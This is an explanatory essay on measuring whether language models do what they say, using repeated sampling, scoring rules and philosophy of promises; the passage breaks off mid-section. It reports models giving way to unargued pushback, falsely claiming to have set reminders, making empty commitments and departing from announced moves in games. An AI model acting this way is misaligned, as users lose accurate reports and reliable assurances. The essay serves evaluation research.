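# Scoring an AI system's predictions of its own behavior against repeated samples

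## Why one conversation cannot settle whether an AI system did what it said

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People often ask these chatbots whether they would refuse a certain request, how they would treat an angry customer, or how often they get a certain kind of question wrong. Some answers are stated intentions, statements that the model will or will not do something in a described situation. Others are self-predictions, forecasts of the model's own behavior, which may be a yes or no, a property of the output such as its length, or a rate. Anyone with access to the model can check such an answer by putting the model in the situation and recording what it does. Statement-behavior agreement is the match between a model's statements about what it would do and what it does.

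In an invented example, a user asks a model how it deals with disagreement, and it answers, "If a user pushes back without a new argument, I will keep my answer." The user asks how often, and the model says 95%. Later the user asks it a factual question, gets a correct answer and replies, "I don't think that's right." The model apologizes and changes its answer. The user has seen only one run, and it is not obvious what anyone can conclude from it about the 95% figure, or even about the model's first statement, which gave no number.

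### How a model produces a response

The context is all the text a model receives before it responds, including the earlier turns of the conversation and any system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service). The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that ends the response. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A sample is one complete response to one context.

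Each sampled token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so a chance choice early in a response can determine the rest. If a user says "I don't think that's right," the reply might plausibly start with "I" or "You". If it starts with "You", it is likely to continue "You're right, I apologize", and the model will then probably revise an answer it would have defended if the reply had started with "I".

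A model can respond differently to the same prompt. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing model outputs, sent one prompt several times to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the first three responses ran to 442, 409 and 368 words. But responses can differ in every sentence and still give the same answer. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) describes a case where the choice itself varies. A user proposes rock, paper, scissors and asks the model to pick one silently, and the model replies that it has chosen. If one copies the conversation at that point and continues each copy, the model can reveal different choices in different copies.

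Jahrens and Martinetz explain that the text so far completely determines a standard model's internal state, so randomness enters only when the software draws a token. The model cannot store a choice anywhere outside the text. Their larger conclusion, that such models cannot think, rests on a narrow definition of thought and is open to dispute, but the argument about the silent choice does not depend on it. That argument also applies to the invented example. When the model produced the sentence "I will keep my answer", it stored only that sentence. The sentence can influence a later response if it is still in the context. Otherwise, any agreement between statement and behavior has to come from the model's training, which shaped both.

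### What carries over from one conversation to the next

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people should not treat systems built on language models as ordinary agents, partly because the models are stateless: they keep no record of one exchange when the next begins. A model has no access to an earlier commitment unless somebody puts it back into the context. An application can supply the conversation history, which makes the responses more consistent, but on their account this only carries text forward, and the apparent persistence depends on who selected, shortened or summarized that text.

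The developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same arrangement from the practical side. Its interface for programmers is stateless by default, so an application has to send the full conversation history along with every request. Anthropic also points out that the earlier turns in the model's name need not have come from the model. A developer can insert a promise that Claude never made, or leave out one that it did make. (A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation so that the application sends only new messages, but it expires five minutes after the last request.)

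Statelessness makes it easier to check a statement. An evaluator can rebuild the exact text up to the user's objection, submit it a hundred times and get a hundred independent responses. Drawing many independent responses from an identical context is called resampling. It would be impossible with a human subject, who would remember the objection the second time.

Some consumer products can carry information from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT has drawn on past conversations as well as saved memories since April 2025, though users can switch both off or open a temporary chat. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" curates memories from the chat history. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade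 to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's internal figures for factual recall as 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. A model's remark about how it handles pushback may or may not therefore carry over into a later conversation.

Memory of this kind adds text to the context, and so does retrieval, where the system looks up documents or old records. The model still draws its response in the same way, but two chats that look identical on the screen may have different contexts because of hidden text the service has added. An evaluator who wants independent samples has to switch these features off or hold their contents fixed.

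### What one kept or broken instance is worth

Suppose someone resamples the invented exchange a very large number of times from just after the user's objection, and the model keeps its answer in 92% of the samples. That share is its keep rate. The model still goes back on its statement in the other 8% of runs, or about 1 in 12, and the user who received an apology may have seen one of those runs.

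The user would have learned even less from seeing the model keep its answer. That result is very likely from a model that keeps its answer 95% of the time, but it is almost as likely from one that does so 92% of the time, and a model at 50% will produce it half the time. The table gives the chance of seeing no change of answer in one, three or ten independent samples.

| True keep rate | No break in 1 sample | No break in 3 samples | No break in 10 samples |
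|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 92% | 92% | 78% | 43% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |

A single kept answer is almost no evidence of whether a model does what it said 95% or 92% of the time, because it is only 1.03 times as likely at 95% (0.95 divided by 0.92). A break is stronger evidence because breaks are rare when the keep rate is high. It is 1.6 times as likely at 92% as at 95%, and four times as likely at 80% as at 95%. Even so, one break is only a reason to look further, unless the statement means "always, without fail". One break refutes such a statement, though no number of kept answers could prove it.

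Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, makes the same case about safety tests, which often take one response per prompt. Broadwater treats each response as an independent Bernoulli trial, a yes-or-no event with a fixed chance, and estimates that chance from a hundred responses to each prompt. At a temperature of 1.0, about 92.4% of responses were free of safety failures, close to the invented 92%. The usual one to three samples per prompt can easily miss failures that rare. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends 4, 8 or 16 samples per test item instead of one. This is an improvement, but sixteen samples from a model with a 92% keep rate would still contain no breaks about a quarter of the time.

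Broadwater's figure comes from a single-author preprint whose main comparison covers GPT-4o and three other models, all well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. It is also an average over many prompts, and the failure rate varied considerably between them. An average of 92.4% could come from a model that fails occasionally on every prompt, or from one that is always safe on most prompts and fails nearly every time on a few.

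A single run is good enough for some purposes, such as scoring a model on a benchmark with many questions, because chance differences on individual questions largely cancel out. *Jais 3* (2026) reports running each model in a family of Arabic-centric models three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the scores moved by less than one point. The spread was larger on a benchmark with only 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. A single conversation provides only one result, so chance differences cannot cancel out.

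A more serious doubt is whether current models vary enough for any of this to matter. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered four frontier models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of winning 20 game tokens or nothing. The sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced each version fifty times. From the choices they worked out the sure amount at which a model was indifferent between the two options, and then how far that amount wandered between repetitions. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the standard deviation was 0.002 tokens, for GPT-5.6 Sol 0.030 and for Grok 4.6 0.034. Claude Opus 5 stood apart at 0.312. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but on this measure a larger number means less stability.)

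Models may respond to pushback less consistently than they choose between gambles over game tokens, so one run may not come close to revealing the rate. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models on the gambles to the models more often working out the expected value and following it. A user who disagrees without giving a reason gives the model nothing similar to calculate. Even for the gambles, it took fifty repetitions of each choice to establish that three of the four models hardly vary and the fourth varies more, a difference that a single run of each could not have shown.

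### The reference class problem

Resampling replaces a single outcome with a rate, but every rate is calculated over some set of runs. This set is called the reference class, and choosing it is an old problem in the philosophy of probability.

The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated this problem with a man called John Smith and some made-up statistics. In his example, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. All three figures can be true, yet each gives a different chance that he will survive the year. Venn thought the problem fairly mild when one class lies inside another, since the more specific figure is usually the better one to use. It is more serious when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose the invented model nearly always keeps its answers on arithmetic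 but often gives way late in long conversations. A long conversation about arithmetic belongs to both classes, and we can't tell from either rate what the model will do there.

Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, gave the now-standard advice to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Statistics about people soon run out as the class narrows, because a class that matches John Smith in every respect has one member. With a language model, an evaluator can rerun an identical context as often as the budget allows, so even the narrowest class can have many cases. But this does not settle which class is the right one for checking a statement. The statement in the example used the general condition "If a user pushes back", without specifying a particular user, question or wording.

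Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most other serious accounts of probability face a version of this problem, not just the account that equates probability with frequency. He separated two questions. The first is what the probability of an event is, and he thought we could dissolve it by accepting that every probability is conditional on something. The second is which conditional probability a person should rely on, and he conceded that this remains open. Applied to the example, his proposal means that the model has no unconditional keep rate. It has one keep rate given this exact context, another given any user who objects without an argument, and so on. Each is a definite quantity that we can estimate, and the dispute is over which one the 95% should be compared with.

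The exchange that ended in an apology belongs to at least four classes that somebody might propose for this purpose:

- The same conversation continued: the statement covers only what the model goes on to do in the conversation where it made the statement.
- The same context sampled again: the class consists of all the responses that the model would give to exactly the same text, up to and including the user's objection.
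- Reworded versions of the situation: the class also takes in other phrasings of the question and the objection, much as *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats a model's correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings.
- Everything the deployed system does: the class is every conversation in which any user pushes back without a new argument, with whatever system prompts, memories and retrieved records the service has attached.

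## Forecasts and promises, and how each is scored

In the invented example, the model said "I will keep my answer" and gave a figure of 95% for the same behavior. The figure is a forecast, which is good if it matches what happens, while the sentence sounds more like a promise, which is good if the model keeps it. A keep rate of 92% is close to the forecast, but the model still breaks its promise in about 8 runs out of 100. An evaluator therefore has to know what the statement means before choosing which runs to count.

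### Predicting and intending

Much of the philosophical work on this difference goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). The same sentence can express either a prediction or an intention, so grammar cannot separate the two. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* illustrates this with a student who says "I am going to fail this exam," which could be a gloomy estimate or a plan. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify the statement. A student predicting failure would cite evidence, such as three weeks of missed lectures, while one planning to fail would explain what failing is good for.

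In Anscombe's best-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists should match the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match, the detective has recorded something wrongly. If the shopper's list doesn't match, correcting the list would be absurd, because "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, an encyclopedia entry (Thompson 1998), describes how the detective fixes a mismatch by changing the list, while the shopper fixes it by changing what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

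The model gave a figure of 95%, but its keep rate was 92%. If the 95% is a forecast, it should have been 92%. If it is a commitment, the figure can stay and the model should keep the commitment more often.

Anscombe also pointed out that an expression of intention can be false because the speaker is lying, or because the speaker means it and then doesn't do it. Resampling can only show that a model did not do what it said. A model might do what it said in every sample without ever having intended to.

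Some philosophers see a closer link between intentions and forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which looks like a claim about the future, and that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Many philosophers infer from this that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Paul Grice objected that this would turn deciding into "licensed wishful thinking", because people who have just made a decision often lack enough evidence that they will carry it out. He thought we work out what we are going to do from the state of our will and what we know about our abilities.

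Other philosophers have described intentions without the matching belief. Donald Davidson's example was a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes, without knowing whether he is succeeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case similar to one of Michael Bratman's, in which a forgetful person intends to mail the bills on the way to work but does not believe they will do it. One way to handle such cases is to treat belief as a matter of degree, so that forming an intention makes people more confident that they will act without making them certain. On this view, a speaker can honestly say "I will keep my answer" while putting the chance of keeping it at 95%.

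### Promising against the evidence

In *Belief and Difficult Action*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić (2012) argues that people can sincerely and rationally say "I will" when the odds are against them. He describes a smoker who decides to quit, knowing that most people need several attempts, and someone who promises to stay with a spouse for life, knowing the divorce rate. If they believe they will succeed, they seem to be ignoring the evidence, but if they don't, the decision does not seem serious or the promise sincere.

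A moderate degree of belief doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the marriage has a 66% chance of lasting, based on the evidence. Someone who is 66% sure that a friend's train will arrive on time can't sincerely assert that it will, and Marušić thinks a promise needs at least as much confidence as an assertion.

Marušić's solution, in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013) and his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), depends on whether the action is up to the speaker. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine a runner who enters a lottery for places in a marathon. The runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, with a place, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but the runner can decide only whether to run. To decide to run, the runner needs reasons why running is worthwhile, but those reasons don't have to show that running is likely.

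On this view, people who estimate their own conduct are trying to discover what they ought to decide. Marušić and Schwenkler think it incoherent to say, "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't." The model's statement in the invented example was nearly the same, but with a 5% chance.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić says that the runner should still treat the odds as information about how difficult the plan is, and use them to judge whether it is worth the effort and how hard to train. He and Schwenkler also accept that a determined runner may not know that the plan will succeed. They compare the runner to someone who does a long calculation correctly, but then learns that people like them often make mistakes in such calculations. That person can no longer claim to know the answer.

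In *From Outside of Ethics*, a review of the book, Vavova (2018) objects that people need to know their chances of failure as well as how hard the task is. On Marušić's view, someone who has failed seven times out of ten may conclude that the next attempt will be hard, but not that it has a 70% chance of failing. A gambler who only expects quitting to be hard might reasonably choose to rely on willpower. One who expects to fail has a much better reason to pay a casino to keep him out. Marušić allows prediction in cases like this, but Vavova thinks the exception undermines his argument. Taking precautions also changes the evidence, because it makes the gambler more likely to succeed, and believing that he will may no longer go against the evidence.

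Marušić thinks that someone who receives a promise should consider whether the speaker is trustworthy, which he distinguishes from estimating how reliable the speaker is. But Vavova makes the related point that people judge both trustworthiness and reliability by looking at the speaker's character and track record.

D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, argue that responsible speakers go by the evidence because a promise invites somebody to rely on it. A friend whose old car often won't start should promise only to try to meet you at the station at five, so that you know to have another way home in mind. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, considers promises to try evasive when the action is entirely up to the speaker, since they present a choice as if it were bad luck.

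D'Cruz and Kalef give the counterexample of a child in the confessional who promises to try never to lie again. Whether she lies is up to her, and she may be fully committed to honesty, but she knows that hardly anyone manages never to lie. D'Cruz and Kalef are more permissive about private decisions, where dwelling on the odds can weaken a person's resolve. Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, also finds it morally problematic to promise against the evidence, but argues that the evidence often supports believing that we will succeed where we or others have failed.

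D'Cruz and Kalef seem to me to be right about statements that other people will rely on. 

The listener suffers if the speaker fails, but can't strengthen the speaker's resolve. For example, a user who wants to test a chatbot's answer by objecting to it needs to know how often the chatbot changes its answer for no reason. Marušić's view doesn't rule out counting how often speakers do what they said they would. It concerns what speakers, and people who trust them, may believe and say about the speakers' actions. An evaluator with a hundred samples can still go by the odds, as a bookmaker would.

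### A speaker that cannot carry a resolve forward

All these arguments are about people, who can remember what they decided. Marušić's runner decides months before the race and can still draw on that decision when the training becomes unpleasant, but a stateless model can't draw on a decision it made in an earlier conversation. Marušić and Schwenkler let an agent go beyond the evidence because the agent's reasoning is supposed to settle what happens. A model's reasoning in one conversation can't settle what happens in another, because it isn't carried over.

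The model's statement is not present in those other conversations, so it does not guide the model's behavior there, though the behavior may still match it. It makes more sense to judge the statement as a forecast, by whether it describes the behavior correctly. The company that trains the model can fix a mismatch by training the model either to give way less often or to give a more accurate number.

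The statement can have some influence while it remains in the context, but it may not work the way a resolve does. David Velleman once proposed that intentions are expectations that people fulfill partly because they want to do what they expect of themselves. Bratman objected that people would then feel just as much pressure to fulfill expectations that are not intentions, such as the expectation of tripping over a step. This is a problem for a theory of human intention, but a program that continues text could well behave in something like this way. "I will probably give way" might make the model more likely to give way, just as "I will keep my answer" might make it less likely. A forecast could then change the rate it was meant to predict.

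Some accounts of promising depend less on the speaker having a lasting intention. Liberman (2020) argues that a promise expresses a resolve and commits the speaker to whatever that resolve would require, even if the speaker doesn't have it. If this applies to language models, lacking a lasting resolve doesn't excuse them from keeping a promise. Thomas Scanlon's analysis, which van Roojen discusses in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, treats "I promise to be there at ten" as equivalent to "I will be there at ten. Trust me." Scanlon's speaker claims to have an intention, but also gives an assurance to someone who cares whether it is true. Chatbot users receive assurances like this.

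*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI assistants in team chats. It defines a commitment by what the assistant owes, to whom and on what condition, without mentioning the assistant's intentions. Only the person who received the promise, someone that person names, or someone the operator's policy authorizes can cancel it. In the paper's tests, though, the promise and the later events are part of the same chat.

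These accounts make it reasonable to call a model's statement a promise, but they also limit who can complain if the model breaks it. The user who read "I will keep my answer" received an assurance, and someone who pushes back in a different conversation did not. The 95% forecast, however, applies to any user who pushes back. Scoring the statement as a promise therefore favors counting runs that involve the original user, while scoring it as a forecast allows many more runs to count.

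A model could perhaps make a sincere promise even about conversations that its intentions cannot affect. Pruss (2020) suggests that a sincere promise requires either an intention to keep it or a belief that one will. He describes a drinker who has broken the same promise so often that he no longer expects to keep it, but who still intends to. A stateless model, by contrast, would have at most a belief about what it will do. An evaluator can check how accurate a model's forecasts are whether or not the model has beliefs in the full sense.

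### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model keeps its answer and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 when the model keeps its answer and 0.9025 when it gives way. If the forecast is q and the true keep rate is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

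The first term on the right depends only on the model's behavior, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. With a keep rate of 0.92, the first term is 0.0736. A forecast of 0.95 adds 0.0009, for a total of 0.0745, and a forecast of 1 adds 0.0064, for a total of 0.0800.

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome keeps a forecaster from scoring better by exaggerating. With the plain distance, an accurate forecast of 92% would have an expected score of 0.147, while a claim of certainty would have a better one, 0.080. Under the Brier score, forecasting the true rate always gives the best expected score. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

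The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table compares the two scores for a model with a true keep rate of 92%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.0880 | 0.334 |
| 92% | 0.0736 | 0.279 |
| 95% | 0.0745 | 0.287 |
| 99% | 0.0785 | 0.378 |
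| 100% | 0.0800 | infinite |

If a model gives way after forecasting that it would keep its answer, the logarithmic score is 3.0 for a forecast of 95%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Each further nine adds 2.3. With a forecast of 100%, a single failure makes the average score infinite, however many other answers the model keeps. The Brier score can't exceed 1 on any sample, so it penalizes a false claim of certainty much less.

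A forecast of 99% can beat one of 80% on the Brier score but lose to it on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is a sensible choice when a claim of certainty might lead somebody to drop a precaution. But it can be unfair to a flat statement such as "I will keep my answer", because people who talk like this rarely mean a probability of exactly 1, and on Marušić's account they are not stating a probability at all. An evaluator could treat "never" as a 1% chance, but the penalty would then depend on that choice, a problem the evaluator can avoid by asking the model for a rate.

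Small errors are hard to detect with either score. In a test of 100 samples, the forecast of 95% gets a better Brier score than the accurate forecast of 92% if the model keeps its answer at least 94 times, which happens in about 30% of such tests. The expected difference between the two forecasts' scores doesn't reach twice its standard error until the test has roughly 1,300 samples.

### Calibrated but uninformative

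A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 95% likely happen 95% of the time, and similarly for every other probability it gives. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing very little. Suppose a model always keeps its answer on 92 out of 100 questions and always gives way on the other 8. A forecaster that gives the model a 92% chance of keeping its answer on every question is perfectly calibrated, but cannot help a user tell the two groups apart. One that says 100% for the 92 questions and 0% for the other 8 is also perfectly calibrated, and tells the user exactly what will happen.

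The forecaster who always says 92% has a Brier score of 0.0736, while the one who separates the questions has a score of 0. Statisticians break the average score into uncertainty, plus calibration error, minus resolution. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. Resolution measures how far the forecaster has sorted cases into groups with different rates. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero, but the first has no resolution and the second has a resolution of 0.0736, equal to the uncertainty.

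The model forecasts 95% for every user who pushes back, so its forecasts have no resolution either, and that would be true even if 95% were exactly right. The forecasts would be more useful if the model gave a higher figure for the kinds of question where it keeps its answer and a lower figure for the kinds where it changes its answer.

### Scoring a promise

To score a promise, an evaluator has to decide how much failure to tolerate. The strictest rule allows none, which is a natural reading of "I will keep my answer". Under this rule, the verdict depends heavily on the number of samples. A model that keeps its answer 99% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a test of 10 samples and a 37% chance of passing a test of 100, and will almost certainly fail a test of 1,000. The evaluator should therefore choose the number of samples in advance.

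A perfect result also doesn't show that a model never fails. A model that fails 3% of the time will still get through 100 samples without a failure in about 5% of tests, so 100 samples without a failure can't rule out a failure rate near 3%. As a rule of thumb, n samples without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at 95% confidence. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 samples without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

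A more lenient rule holds the model to the rate it gave. If that rate was 95%, the rule allows at most 5 failures in 100 samples. But a model whose true rate is exactly 95% will exceed 5 failures by chance in 38% of tests, and a model whose true rate is 92% will pass 18% of tests.

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty the sampling leaves. The Wilson interval is suitable for rates close to 0% or 100%. If s is the share of kept answers in n samples, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

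[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 92 of 100 sampled answers match the model's prediction, the confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 85% to 96%. That is compatible with the model's predicted rate of 95%, but also with a rate of 86%. With 920 matches out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 90% to 94%, and 95% is no longer plausible. These calculations assume independent samples from one context. If the samples come from several questions, answers to the same question will tend to agree, so the uncertainty about other questions will be larger than the interval suggests.

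When the interval includes the promised rate, the verdict depends on whether the evaluator gives the model the benefit of the doubt. The evaluator may call the promise broken only if the whole interval lies below 95%, which takes at least 10 failures in 100 samples. A stricter rule is to call the promise kept only if the whole interval lies above 95%. The model would then need a perfect result with 100 samples, but could fail up to 36 times with 1,000. The stricter rule makes more sense if someone will depend on the promise.

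A model can also do better than it said it would. If it keeps its answer in all 100 samples, the interval runs from about 96% to 100%. The promise to keep its answer at least 95% of the time appears to hold, but the forecast of 95% was too low. The table applies each rule to a stated rate of 95% and a test of 100 samples.

| Verdict rule | What counts as kept | Verdict on 92 out of 100 | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% |
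|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no failures allowed | 100 | Broken | 0.6% |
| Promise, at most 5% failures in the test | 95 or more | Broken | 62% |
| Promise, broken only if the interval is entirely below 95% | 91 or more | Kept | 97% |
| Promise, kept only if the interval is entirely above 95% | 100 | Not shown to be kept | 0.6% |
| Forecast, accurate if the interval includes 95% | 91 to 99 | Accurate | 97% |

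## The view that a statement binds only its own conversation

Every verdict in the table above is based on a count of kept answers, so it depends on which runs are included. Under the narrowest proposal, only continuations of the conversation containing the prediction count. On this view, a model that says "I will keep my answer" breaks its promise if it gives way when the same user pushes back in that conversation. Giving way to someone else in another conversation doesn't break the promise, just as you don't break yours when a neighbor fails to do what you said you would do.

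Whether the comparison is valid depends on who or what is speaking when a chatbot writes "I". The comparison seems wrong at first because the same model wrote both responses.

### What "I" refers to in a chat

In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who chat with a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him describe the system by its behavior without settling whether it has a mind. He argues that this quasi-agent is a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware it runs on.

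*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out how Chalmers reaches this view. He first rejects the idea that we are talking to the model itself, because a popular model runs many conversations at once and will defend claims in some that it retracts in others. He then considers the particular piece of hardware that runs the model for some period. But several machines may serve a single conversation, and the user would then be talking to a series of individuals without noticing. Chalmers wants an individual that lasts through the conversation, so he moves on to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on.

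A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, explains the idea with an Amazon shopping cart. The cart is implemented by hardware around the world, not held on any single machine, but shoppers can put things in it and find them there later. The cart is real enough to use, and Chalmers thinks the entity in a chat is too.

The last step deals with services that switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model. A virtual instance runs on one model, so the switch would bring in a new individual. Chalmers avoids this by identifying the individual with a thread, a sequence of virtual instances, each inheriting the conversational context of the one before. *Where is the Mind?* rejects this step and holds that the individual changes when the model does.

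Chalmers compares his view to *Severance*, a television series about office workers whose memories of work and home are surgically separated. The person at work does not know what the person at home has agreed to, though they share a body. Similarly, two conversations with one model share the trained network, but neither has access to the other's contents.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds these concepts useful but objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. That may be a serious gap in an account of minds, but it matters less for scoring a promise, because the mechanics determine whether the earlier statement can affect the later response.

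### A promise inside one thread

Chalmers's abstract does not discuss promises, but his view implies fairly directly that a promise made in one conversation does not bind responses in another. Normally only the person who made a promise can keep or break it. If the speaker is a thread, the speaker of "I will keep my answer" exists only in the conversation where it was said, and a response in any other conversation comes from a different speaker who did not make the promise.

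The view also helps with the previous section's difficulty that a stateless model cannot carry a resolve forward, because within a conversation the text carries it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends what it calls realism about characters, the view that the characters people meet in conversations with AI exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, a character's earlier mental states cause later ones, much as an experience causes a memory. The opposing view, illusionism, treats the characters as mere appearances. If realism is right, a character can form an intention when it makes a statement and still have it when the user objects ten messages later.

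*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* also makes a weaker claim, that it can be useful to treat characters as if they had mental states that continue over a conversation. That is enough for an evaluator, who only needs a reason to attribute the statement and the later response to the same speaker.

The dispute between Chalmers and *Where is the Mind?* can change a verdict. Suppose the service switches the invented conversation to another model after the statement and before the user's objection. On Chalmers's view, the speaker is the same and the promise still holds. *Where is the Mind?* implies that the second model is a new speaker, which has inherited a promise it didn't make. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping the model fixed, but a user of a commercial service often can't.

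Memory features raise a similar problem. A service might copy "I keep my answers under pressure" from one chat into the hidden context of the next. It is hard to say whether one shared sentence is enough to make the two chats a single conversation.

Under this view, an evaluator can still measure a keep rate for a single conversation by copying it just after the statement, adding the same objection to every copy and counting how often the model keeps its answer. Each copy has the original context, so each has an equal claim to be the original speaker. The model's 95% is then a forecast of how often it would keep its answer if *this* user pushed back.

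Repeated objections within one copy are a poor substitute for separate copies. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so three objections in a row do not give three independent samples. A model that has just apologized and changed its answer is in a different position from one that has just defended it.

### Promises that reach beyond the conversation

If the speaker exists only in one conversation, it cannot promise some things. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a practical version of this problem in *Empty Commitments*. Suppose a chatbot replies, "I will remind you tomorrow." The program is idle between messages, so no reminder will arrive unless it has a scheduling tool. They call this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of a later action that nothing in the system's tools or setup can carry out. A reader can find the fault immediately by comparing the reply with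 the list of tools.

A commitment can be empty because the system has no tool to perform the action, won't be running when the action is due, or can't contact a third party the action requires, as in "A colleague will call you back."

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as a request to remember a shellfish allergy for next time. They sent them to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their setup, 45.9% of responses failed. Most of these contained an empty commitment, but 8.7% of all responses included a false claim that the model had already done something, such as setting a reminder. Requests to remember something for next time, which invite a promise that would have to be kept in a later conversation, had the highest failure rate, at 82%.

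The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, usually because it explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged all the responses, including its own. Human annotators found it too strict with the smaller models. Even if every doubtful case counts in those models' favor, their failure rate is at least 31.5%.

Telling the smaller models what their setup allowed reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools. When they had a scheduler, about 15% of responses failed whether or not they were told. Even with the scheduler available, the models didn't use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. Stricter instructions worked better but also led the models to refuse reminders they could have set. Having the model rewrite replies the judge had flagged removed more failures and caused fewer needless refusals.

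Tang and colleagues treat promises that depend on the user's next message separately, because the system does run again when the user writes. A conversation can therefore keep the promise "If you push back, I will keep my answer." But if the speaker is a thread, saying "If *any* user pushes back, I will keep my answer" would be a promise on behalf of other threads it cannot reach, like promising that a colleague will call.

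### Models that announce a move and then choose one

A model may break a promise that it was able to keep. Economists have a standard way to study this, using games in which players announce a move and then privately choose one. They call the announcements cheap talk, because a player faces no penalty for making one or for ignoring it.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six such games with three to five players. In the diner's dilemma, for example, the players split a restaurant bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. Each prompt gave the model its own announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its actual move. Shi and colleagues drew five samples per scenario at a temperature of 1.0 and took the most common answer. They list 1,347 scenarios in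 their design, but their figures on agreement between samples cover only about 756 per model. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

That figure is less damning than it seems, because it doesn't measure how often models break their own promises. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and they included some that no sensible player would make. Three of the games offer two moves and three offer six. If every announcement comes up equally often, a model that ignores its announcement will depart from it half the time in the two-move games and five times out of six in the six-move games, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. The overall rate of 56.6% suggests that the announcements had only a modest influence on most of the models.

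The models' explanations support the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 departures for signs that the model recognized it was going back on an announcement. For most models, the majority of departures scored low. In those cases, the models seem to have worked out the best move without considering the announcement much, although a written explanation may omit part of what produced the choice.

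A second set of experiments let the models write their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose a move. The prompt for the move included the player's own plan and announcement. The researchers ran each of the 126 conditions 20 times, which produced about 126,000 decisions.

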